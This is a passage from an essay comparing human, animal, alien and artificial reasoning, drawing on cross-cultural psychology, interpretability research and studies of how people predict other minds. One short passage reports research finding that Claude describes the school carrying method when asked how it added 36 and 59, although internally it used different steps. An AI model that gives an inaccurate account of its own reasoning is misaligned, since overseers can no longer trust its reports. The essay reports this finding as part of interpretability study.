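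Scribner and Cole then separated the effects of schooling from those of literacy by studying the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script, which many learn from friends or relatives without going to school. Knowing the script did little for people's performance on syllogisms, whereas attending an English-language school improved it, especially the way they explained their answers. More recently, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned much better from unfamiliar premises when the experimenter said that the premises described another planet, which suggests that the adults already had the ability to reason this way.

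People in different cultures also generalise from cases differently. When told that one disease affects rats and whales and another affects rats and mice, American students tend to judge the first more likely to affect all mammals, because rats and whales are so different. In the 1990s a group including the anthropologist Scott Atran put similar questions to Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala. The villagers sorted animals into much the same family tree as the students did, but their answers often ignored how different the animals were. They thought about how a disease would spread between those animals through their diet or habitat. Later work found that American tree experts reasoned similarly about tree diseases. This suggests that detailed knowledge of living things explains at least part of the difference, and that the students relied on an abstract rule about diversity because they knew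 so little else about the animals.

### East and West

Richard Nisbett and colleagues claimed more broadly that East Asian reasoning is holistic, attending to context and relationships and tolerating contradiction, while Western reasoning is analytic, picking out objects, sorting them into categories and applying rules. In one experiment, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed short animations of fish to Japanese and American students. The Japanese students mentioned the surroundings about 60 per cent more often, and were more likely to have trouble recognising a fish when it reappeared against a new background.

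Other experiments tested how people respond to contradiction. In 1999 Kaiping Peng and Nisbett gave Chinese and American students pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. Americans who read both findings were more confident in the more plausible one than Americans who read it alone. Chinese students who read both moved towards a compromise, and gave the less plausible finding more credit than Chinese students who read it alone.

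Later results have been mixed. A 2005 eye-tracking study reported that Chinese students looked at backgrounds more than Americans did, but Kris Evans and colleagues found no such difference in 2009. In 2015 Hugo Mercier and colleagues revisited the experiments on contradiction and found that Eastern and Western participants behaved similarly. The evidence is better for a difference in attention and description than for a difference in logic. People who prefer compromise need not believe a contradiction, since two conflicting studies can each be partly right.

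People also differ within countries. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues asked more than a thousand Chinese students which two of three things belong together, such as a train, a bus and some tracks. Students from rice-growing regions more often paired the train with the tracks, and students from wheat-growing regions more often paired it with the bus. Talhelm suggests that rice farming makes people think in terms of relationships because neighbours have to share water and labour. In 2024 he and Xiawei Dong reported a similar contrast between two state farms in northern China, where the government had in effect assigned people to one crop or the other. These studies measure which pairing comes to mind first, though anybody who pairs the train with the tracks can also see what it has in common with a bus.

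### Witches and their relatives

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s and described their beliefs about witchcraft in a 1937 book. The Azande consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken, asking a question, and taking the bird's death or survival as the answer. For important matters, they repeated the question with a second chicken and reversed the meaning of the outcomes, so that if death meant "yes" the first time, it meant "no" the second. A reliable verdict therefore required one bird to die and the other to live. When the results clashed, the Azande concluded that something had gone wrong, perhaps because the poison was bad or someone had broken a taboo, rather than accepting both answers.

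Their theory of witches seemed to contain a worse contradiction. They believed that witchcraft was a substance in the body that passed from father to son and from mother to daughter, and that an autopsy could reveal it. Since the clan traced its descent through men, one proven male witch should have meant that every man in his clan was a witch. The Azande saw the sense of this argument when Evans-Pritchard put it to them but did not accept its conclusion, and in practice they suspected only the witch's close kin. He explained that they had no theoretical interest in the subject and wanted to know who was harming them now.

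Evans-Pritchard held that the Azande reasoned well from premises that do not fit reality, which science describes better. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), the philosopher Peter Winch objected to judging them by this standard, arguing that ideas about what is real get their sense from a way of life. He said that Zande beliefs about witchcraft helped people cope with misfortune and with resentment between neighbours, and were not a rival scientific theory. He thought that a European who pressed these beliefs to a contradiction had misunderstood them, because the Azande had no reason to take them that far.

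Winch's point about purposes is good but doesn't cover everything, because the Azande also used the oracle to find out ordinary facts, such as whether a journey would be safe. A traveller who trusts the oracle can be wrong about that by his own standards. The supposed contradiction may also not have been one. Evans-Pritchard reported that witchcraft could lie "cool" and inactive in someone who never harmed anybody, so a man might inherit the substance without being a witch in the sense that mattered. The sociologist David Bloor compared this with the way Europeans define a murderer as someone who deliberately kills, yet exempt bomber pilots. Both societies protect a useful belief by drawing a distinction when someone challenges it.

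None of these people is a logical alien in Frege's sense, since they notice clashes and do something about them. They differ in which clashes they look for and in how hard they try to remove one that causes no difficulty in daily life.

### Whose inferences are "ours"?

If people vary this much, the claim that aliens "would reason as we do" must specify who "we" are. Most psychological evidence comes from an unusual group. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of the participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12 per cent of the world's people. Many were university students, the people most used to accepting a stranger's premises.

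"Our" way of reasoning might mean what most people do, or what they accept after someone explains it to them. In the Monty Hall problem, these give opposite answers. An alien that switched doors at once would agree with probability theory but disagree with nearly everyone who meets the puzzle for the first time. Those who predict that aliens will reason as we do presumably mean the corrected answers. If so, they are predicting that aliens will share our best norms, and experiments on typical people are poor evidence about that.

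The differences between human cultures also seem to lie mostly in which mode of reasoning people use first. A year or two of school, or a story about another planet, is enough to get someone to make an inference they had seemed unable to make. We would expect this if people everywhere have much the same modes of reasoning and learn from their society when to use each one. An alien might lack some of these modes, and a story would not help it make inferences that depend on them.

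### One planet and one family tree

All humans are closely related, so the traits they share could come from a few hundred thousand years of common ancestry rather than from anything intelligence requires. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived perhaps 6 or 7 million years ago, that of humans and pigeons about 320 million years ago, and that of humans and bumblebees well over 500 million years ago.

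Animals more distantly related to us are more informative, but it is also harder to establish how they make inferences. If bees do reason by exclusion, the ability probably evolved more than once, which would be a reason to expect it in alien minds too. But even the ancestor we share with bees probably had nerve cells whose connections could strengthen or weaken with experience, so the ability may have evolved twice from the same kind of cells.

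People also designed all of these tests, with their cups, boxes and paper strips, to look for inferences that people recognise. The chimpanzees passed with half a grape and their relatives struggled with four cups, so a failure may reflect the task rather than the animal's ability. O'Madagain thinks our knowledge of other animals' intelligence is limited most by our ability to find good ways to test it. An animal with a useful mode of inference that no human has thought of would score at chance.

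Every species tested so far also lives among solid objects that stay where they are put, so it benefits from learning that food missing from one of two possible places must be in the other. An alien creature might instead feed on drifting clouds of chemicals, which spread, merge and fade. A cloud could be in both places or in neither, so the creature could infer little about one place from finding no food in the other. It could accept "A or B, not A, so B" as logically valid but not be in the habit of using it, because it could seldom be sure that "A or B" was true.

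## Comparisons of human reasoning with artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks let us compare human reasoning with systems that inherited nothing from the ancestor we share with bees and have never had to find food. A neural network is a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. Its settings start out random, and a training program gradually adjusts them until the outputs are right more often. Researchers can also read every number inside a network, change any of them and rerun the same problem, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee's brain.

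Networks are still imperfect evidence about minds in general. People designed them, with some inspiration from nerve cells. Large language models, the networks that can hold a conversation, learned mostly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. If one of them reasons as we do, it may have learned to do so from that text. Small networks that learn a single task without any text avoid this problem, though they can do much less.

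### Adding on a circle

One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network did it. In their version the numbers wrapped around at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 20 comes after 19.

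At first the network only memorised the sums it saw in training. Much later it began to answer new ones correctly, an apparently sudden change that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been gradually developing a general method for some time, and that training then removed the memorised answers that had been masking it.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the method. To add *a* and *b*, the network does the following:

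1. It places each number on a circle, recording its position as the cosine and sine of an angle, ω*a* or ω*b*.
2. It combines the two positions using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(ω(*a* + *b*)) = cos ω*a* cos ω*b* − sin ω*a* sin ω*b*.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

On a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 4 is at 120. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

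With 113 numbers on one circle, an answer off by 1 still scores 0.998, so the network uses several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. Suppose each number on a second circle is 40/113 of a turn past the previous one. The same wrong answer scores −0.61 there, for a total of 0.39, while the right answer totals 2. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting selected frequencies from the network's calculations and measuring the effect.

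Few people would add with cosines, but turning a clock hand through one angle and then another does the same thing. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar method in another kind of network, a diffusion model of the sort that generates pictures. This model received its numbers as images and also combined them through trigonometric identities.

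Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between parts of the input. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition by methods that don't rely on these identities. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined whether networks learn the same methods for related operations and found mixed evidence. The networks all used methods from one family, but which of them a given network used was arbitrary.

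*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that neural networks trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition, much as a slide rule does. Researchers had suspected a method that people would find harder to interpret, because the networks appeared to use every frequency at once. But the researchers had been using a mathematical tool suited to addition. When the equivalent tool for multiplication was used, the pattern was simple.

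In arithmetic that wraps around at 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the ninth power (4 + 5 = 9). The powers repeat every six steps, so the ninth is the same as the third, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The suspicion that the network's method was alien was a small case of anthropectomy, the mistaken denial of human-like traits to something nonhuman.

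These networks were not trained on human text, so they give some support to Minsky's prediction that separate minds will find the same ideas. But people chose the task and trained the networks to produce its exact answers.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. They built an approximate copy out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested their conclusions by suppressing features in the original model.

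ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* explains that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. According to ByteByteGo, this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing and learned to do it separately, during training. One reason Anthropic had given for doing such research was doubt about whether the steps Claude writes out are the ones it took.

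The two methods would produce different mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85. A model whose rough estimate came out too high could output 105, which forgetting to carry would never produce. The case also suggests caution about any account aliens might send of their own reasoning, since it might be one they had learned to give, and they might sincerely believe it.

In other cases the model's steps were more like a person's. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended partly on the intermediate step. The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

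Nobody knows how typical such examples are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. A method for finding recognisable ideas may also work best where the model's reasoning is familiar.

### What different networks have in common

To reason about dogs, a mind needs some way to represent them. In a network, a *representation* is the list of numbers that the network produces internally in response to an input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks become larger and train on more varied data and tasks, their representations converge. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" both come from the same world, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text should learn the same statistical model of that world.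 The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

If this is right, it matters for aliens too, since they live in the same universe. But it is hard to measure whether two networks agree, because their lists of numbers may have different lengths, and the seventh number in one has no connection with the seventh in the other. Researchers therefore compare relationships between items. They might show 1,024 pictures to one network and the captions to another, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If three of the ten neighbours of a dog picture are also neighbours of its caption, that item scores 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance. Global measures instead compare how similar items are across all the pairs in the collection, of which there are more than half a million.

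Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike on these measures even when they have nothing in common. First, larger networks usually produce longer lists, and with long lists and few items, the global measures show resemblances in pure noise. Second, larger networks tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match rises from 144 with two 12-layer networks to 2,304 with two 48-layer networks.

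The remedy was to shuffle the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, calculate the score again, and repeat this many times. A real score counts only if it beats about 95 per cent of the shuffled ones:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score of 0.40 becomes 0.37 if the threshold is 0.05, but only 0.14 if it is 0.30.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It reduced the correlation between a common global measure of similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, and named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

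*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each representation, it joins all 1,024 items into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then checks which links two representations share. Larger models also agreed more on this measure. Agreement fell sharply when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well. Under a rule that gave a link about 0.4 of its full weight if its two lengths differed by 10 per cent, 35 to 39 per cent of the agreement remained. A stricter rule was bound to lower the score, but this one also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree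 more.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks agree about relationships but not distances because they share a table of which objects have which attributes. Two networks may both represent an orange as round, edible and sweet, and so place it near a peach, but give those attributes different weights. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agree more about common words than rare ones. The results suggest that the noise in a representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common has half the noise.

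This last finding suggests that two minds should agree most about things both have encountered often. But people had already selected the material used with these networks. The photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and the 1,024 test items came from Wikipedia. A species with other senses and surroundings could build an excellent statistical model of its world without having anything like the concepts we represent as most similar to "dog".

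*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts that networks align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it as they converge on each other. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) ask what makes an internal state stand for a dog. If a horse in poor light triggers the same state, the state might stand for dogs, for dogs or dimly lit horses, or for a certain pattern of light. Two networks could match perfectly without settling which of these their states represent. To settle it, they think researchers must look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

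### Similar mistakes and different habits

Comparisons of behaviour are easier to make, but at first sight their results conflict. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. When soup is on the stove and somebody turns the stove on, nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it will probably get colder, but people and models often get this wrong. Both also do better on problems about being north of a city than about being north of a painting, although the geometry is the same.

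The people were right 71 per cent of the time. The model that matched them best, a fairly small one called gemma-4-12b, was right 61 per cent of the time, and its results across problem types had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. Carelessness does not seem to explain the human errors, because a second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when given the same problems again.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. By changing a word or two at a time, they identified artificial neurons that responded to particular content, such as soup or paintings, and others that responded to the abstract structure of the problem. Interfering with the content-sensitive neurons reduced the models' resemblance to people more than interfering with the others did. They infer that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns when they reason about everyday life.

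Shared errors are still only indirect evidence of a shared process, because nobody interfered with neurons in the human participants. The models also learned from people's descriptions of kitchens, so they could have absorbed our associations without sharing the mechanism that formed them. Simple statistics on which words occur together did not account for the match, but that rules out only the crudest form of this explanation.

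The most capable models gave answers less like people's than weaker models did. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent. Because people make mistakes, greater accuracy again limits how closely a model can agree with them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 50 models 258 experiments from cognitive science, and larger and newer models matched people better. But many of those experiments ask questions with no right answer, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to an accident. On such questions, a more capable model can become better at giving the human answer, because there is no correct answer for it to give instead.

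Even so, the match was far from complete. Wu and colleagues measured it with R², which is 1 when a model's average answers rise and fall exactly in step with people's. The best models reached 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments. When the researchers split the human participants into two groups and compared them, R² was 0.93 for text and 0.92 for video. The models' scores on mathematics and programming tests had improved much faster over the same two years.

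People also draw conclusions that logic doesn't require. Suppose that Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50," and Paul does not mow it. Most people conclude that he didn't get the €50, although he might have got it for some other reason. But if Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," people assume that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People made both kinds of inference in all four languages. Some models followed strict logic perfectly but didn't make the further inferences that people make by considering why somebody would say the sentence. Others applied one interpretation to every sentence.

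Architecture explains some of the differences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews experiments on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." People lose track of which noun goes with which verb as such sentences get longer. A large language model can keep the whole sentence available, and after seeing a few examples it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Retaining so much can also skew a model's judgements. When models rate how natural a sentence sounds, a picture shown beforehand pulls their ratings towards the middle of the scale, but it hardly affects people, who have limited memories and have learned to discard information.

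In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the most sweeping case that language models and humans reason differently. They describe a language model as a random walk through possible words, guided by what is likely to come next. In their view, it has no beliefs or model of the world, and making it larger will not give it either. They list seven ways human judgement differs, including sensory contact with the world, motivation, and awareness of one's own uncertainty.

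Several of these differences are real, but the description of the random walk does not establish as much as they want. It covers how a model emits words, but not how the model calculates which words are likely. The experiment with Dallas and Texas shows that this calculation can include a step that represents an unmentioned U.S. state, and that the answer changes when researchers alter that step. One could also describe a person's speech as a sequence of muscle contractions, each with some probability given the last, without learning whether the person had any beliefs.

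### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof relies only on Lean's three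 standard axioms.

This is a striking agreement about a norm between reasoners that are built differently. Nobody had to trust Claude or know how it thinks to establish that its conclusion follows from the axioms. We could check an alien proof the same way if we could decode its language. But the agreement covers only what follows from the axioms. One of Lean's axioms implies the law of excluded middle, so an intuitionist could accept every result of the checking programs and still object to the axioms.

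The proof is weaker evidence that other minds would arrive at our norms by themselves, because Claude learned from human mathematics, an expert guided it for months, and people had designed Lean and chosen the problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

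The checks also do not show what reasoning process produced the proof. A proof shows why a theorem is true but need not record how anyone found it, just as the answer 408 does not show how someone multiplied 17 by 24. Checking a proof is also not the same as understanding it. Torres notes that the checks did not explain the argument, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide within two days with help from three AI systems, but the guide relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

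Some of this obscurity may be temporary. On 25 November a version of the proof appeared with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. If a proof can shrink that much in five days, its original length was weak evidence of how far its ideas are beyond human understanding. Human mathematicians also tend to find clumsy proofs first and improve them later.

### Four kinds of alienness

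People who call an artificial system "alien" may mean quite different things. *Xeno-Interpretability* distinguishes four:

- *Capability*. The system can do things that we can't, though we understand what it has done.
- *Goals*. It wants or tends towards something different, which we could still describe.
- *Ideas*. It has thoughts that people were unlikely to have but can follow once they hear them.
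- *Distinctions*. It sorts the world in ways for which humans have no adequate concept.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is alien in capability and perhaps in some of its ideas. Whyte's imaginary planet, where "prime" applies only to numbers that come in pairs, is alien only in its ideas, since a paragraph is enough to explain the concept. Most of the paper concerns alien distinctions, which it calls *xeno-representations* when they occur inside a network.

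Identifying a pattern of activity in a neural network is different from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a pattern, predict when it will appear, and measure what changes when they suppress it, without being able to say what it stands for. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in a piece of music, an exception to a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. People would say that each upsets an expectation, but the network might be grouping them by a more exact property that this phrase describes only roughly.

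The paper argues that many such distinctions are possible. A system with *N* possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing them into two groups. For 300 states, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most of the divisions have no short description. But a network doesn't use most of them. The argument allows for xeno-representations but doesn't show that any exist, and all the paper's examples are hypothetical.

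Researchers who look inside neural networks have so far found mostly familiar concepts. The paper compares the absence of unfamiliar ones to Fermi's puzzle about why we have seen no aliens in such a large universe. Its explanation is that researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, and search for the matching pattern. Even when they begin with the network, they tend to judge a discovery by whether they can give it a sensible name. Tests of animal reasoning have the same bias.

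The paper also points out that networks can agree with each other without people being able to understand them. Two networks could converge on a distinction that no human has drawn, so even a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis would not guarantee that their shared model matched ours. Researchers can also mistake an unfamiliar method for one that humans can't understand. Networks that multiply seemed to use an uninterpretable method until somebody analysed them with the right mathematics. Repeated failure to interpret a pattern does not show whether it is a concept that humans are unable to form or one that nobody has thought of trying.

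## How one mind can model another built differently

An observer can sometimes predict what another mind will do without being able to interpret its thoughts. People make such predictions in four main ways: by imagining themselves in the other mind's place, working out what it would be rational for it to do, extrapolating from its past behavior, or examining how it works inside. Each method relies on a different fact about the other mind, so each fails under different conditions.

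### Imagining oneself in its place

Suppose a woman leaves her keys on a table, and someone moves them to a drawer while she is out. Her husband, who saw this, predicts that she will look on the table first, though he knows nothing about her neurons. He imagines believing that the keys are still on the table, notices where he would look, and concludes that she will look there too. This is *self-simulation*, predicting what another mind will think by imagining oneself in its place.

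Yudkowsky points out that a human brain is far too complicated for anyone to predict from an abstract theory. People instead predict each other by setting their own brain, which is of the same kind, to imitate the other person's anger or beliefs. They can do this without understanding how either brain works. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference" and suggests that humans evolved to do it because the only minds our ancestors had to predict in detail were human ones.

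Self-simulation works well when people differ in what they know or feel, provided that the predictor can imagine having the same belief or feeling, but it works badly when minds differ in architecture. Yudkowsky gives the example of an alien from a universe with four dimensions of space. We can say that it sees in four dimensions, but we can't rearrange our own visual system to see as it does. Similarly, an alien with no sense of humour that watched a Marx Brothers film would struggle to understand why anyone would choose to watch it.

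The two species that disagreed about the ninth planet would have this problem with each other. Suppose a member of the species with the enormous memory tries to predict the other species' opinion by simulation. It imagines having visited the same eight planets, finds the one most like the ninth, and predicts that the other species will say somebody built the lights. But the other species says they are natural. The simulator used the right evidence but applied its own inference process to it. It could have predicted correctly by calculating the two average temperatures, but that would have been applying a theory of the other species, not simulating it.

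Self-simulation can also mislead people about things that aren't minds. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group, much as a prudent person in charge might recommend. In the 1970s Michael Wade tested selection between groups by repeatedly founding new colonies of flour beetles from the smallest existing ones. The colonies became smaller, but partly because the beetles ate more of one another's eggs and young. Yudkowsky describes natural selection as a "Real Alien" because it produces complicated designs without feelings for us to imagine.

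Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, gives a more general reason why self-simulation fails. He argues that a thought's implications come from the rest of the mind it belongs to. One person can predict what another will do with a coffee cup because both connect cups with thirst, hot liquid and washing up. An alien might have an internal state that occurs whenever it sees a coffee cup but connect that state with none of these things. We could then know that it was "thinking about the cup" and still have almost no idea what it would do next.

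Benson-Tilsen adds that abstract assumptions can be more deceptive than obvious ones. Most people will notice that they are being anthropomorphic if they expect an alien to feel fear. They are less likely to notice if they expect it to make a rough plan and then fill in the details, although most of the evidence that minds plan this way also comes from humans.

This is a strong objection to relying on imagination alone, but people can sometimes learn the context they lack. A beginner at chess may have no idea why a strong player gave up a bishop, but may understand the same move after a year of practice. Benson-Tilsen accepts that people might understand an unfamiliar mind by studying it, though he expects this to be slow. He also allows for exceptions where something other than the mind's construction constrains what it does, as in a proof or a negotiation. For example, we might be able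 to predict the next line of an alien's proof even if we could predict nothing else about the alien.

### How far people correct for themselves

In 2004 Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar, Leaf Van Boven and Thomas Gilovich proposed that people estimate someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting it until the result seems plausible, which would tend to leave the estimate too close to their own view. In the experiments, participants judged how people who knew less than they did would understand something, such as an ambiguous message. Participants took longer to answer that someone would see it differently than to answer that someone would see it as they did. Their answers were more egocentric when they had to hurry and less so when they could earn money for accuracy.

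People may use their own attitudes as a starting point only when judging someone who seems similar to them. In 2013 Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell asked participants to report their own attitudes and to judge another person's. When the other person seemed similar, participants took longer to answer the further their judgment was from their own attitude, as they would if they were adjusting from it step by step. This pattern did not appear when the person seemed dissimilar, so participants may have relied on something else, such as a stereotype.

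The same habit affects predictions about artificial systems. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the model's average choice. The table gives average results for four of the decisions.

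| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| How often the player cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen in the two-thirds game | 51 | 49 | 24 |

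In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. In the two-thirds game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33, and one who expects them all to pick 33 should pick 22. The model's average was near 22, but people expected it to pick about the same number as they did.

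In eight of the nine decisions, the average prediction was only 8 to 20 per cent of the way from the average human choice to the model's. In the other, the 100-token bet, people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet much less. Participants also projected their individual tastes. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average in the simplest gift decision typically predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more than others predicted. The same pattern appeared in a gift decision that participants had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better.

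He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict human choices instead. This group projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but predicted much more accurately. When the stranger received double, they predicted an average gift of 25 tokens, and the actual average was 21. The first group had been off by 31 tokens for GPT-4o. So projection may do little harm when predictor and target are alike, and people don't seem to project much less when the two differ.

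Some of the error may simply come from ignorance. Someone who doesn't know how a language model handles money may default to the human answer. GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and newer models might behave more as people expect.

He and colleagues also show that someone who overestimates how similar a machine is to them can be worse off when the machine improves. Suppose a person can either act on a rough default, with an average squared error of 1, or hand the decision to a machine. The machine's choices are always off by 2.1, a squared error of 4.41, but the person thinks they are off by only half that, 1.05. That would still give a squared error of 1.10, which is worse than the default, so the person keeps the decision. If engineers then reduce the machine's error to 1.9, the person thinks it is 0.95, expects a squared error of 0.90, and hands over the decision.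 The actual squared error is 3.61, compared with 1 for the default.

### Working out what would be rational

Under Dennett's intentional stance, the predictor asks what an agent *should* do, given its situation, instead of what the predictor would do. In the essay *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes the method as a series of steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world.
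3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those wants if its beliefs are true.

Dennett contrasts this with two other ways to predict what something will do. Taking the *physical stance* means using the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means relying on what the thing is built to do, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

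The intentional stance does not require the other mind to resemble ours inside. If an alien wants to reach a star and knows of two routes that differ only in the fuel they need, we can expect it to take the one that needs less, whether it thinks with nerve cells or with currents in an ocean.

People adopt this stance easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as living things with aims. *LLMorphism* (2026), a paper on how people compare themselves with language models, suggests that fluent language prompts the stance especially strongly, because for most of history only people produced it. Predictions made this way can succeed even if the description of the inner workings is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-like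 performance need not come from a human-like mind.

Dennett then imagined Martians so clever that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order in other words, or asked a colleague to do it, and the market would have responded the same way. Dennett thought Martians who didn't notice this would be missing a real pattern in the world.

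In another example, a Martian and a person from Earth compete to predict what will happen next. They hear a woman on the telephone tell her husband that he can bring his boss home to dinner within the hour, and ask him to buy wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles, and can't see how the person did it with so little information.

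A critic could reply that the Martians lack only a convenient summary, because they could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other words. But they would have to know which of countless possible changes to try. To group together all the ways of placing an order, they would already need to understand much of what we mean by an order. The critic is right that the Martians' forecasts would be no less accurate without this understanding, so aliens could predict us perfectly without sharing any of our ways of thinking.

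Predictions that assume an agent is rational go wrong when the agent makes mistakes or lacks the time to find the best option. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported how people in Israel answered two hypothetical questions about money. In the first, 80 per cent of respondents preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In the second, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

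Either preference is reasonable on its own. But suppose people multiply the value they place on a sum, *u*, by the probability of receiving it. The first preference means that

*u*(3,000) > 0.8 × *u*(4,000)

and dividing both sides by four gives

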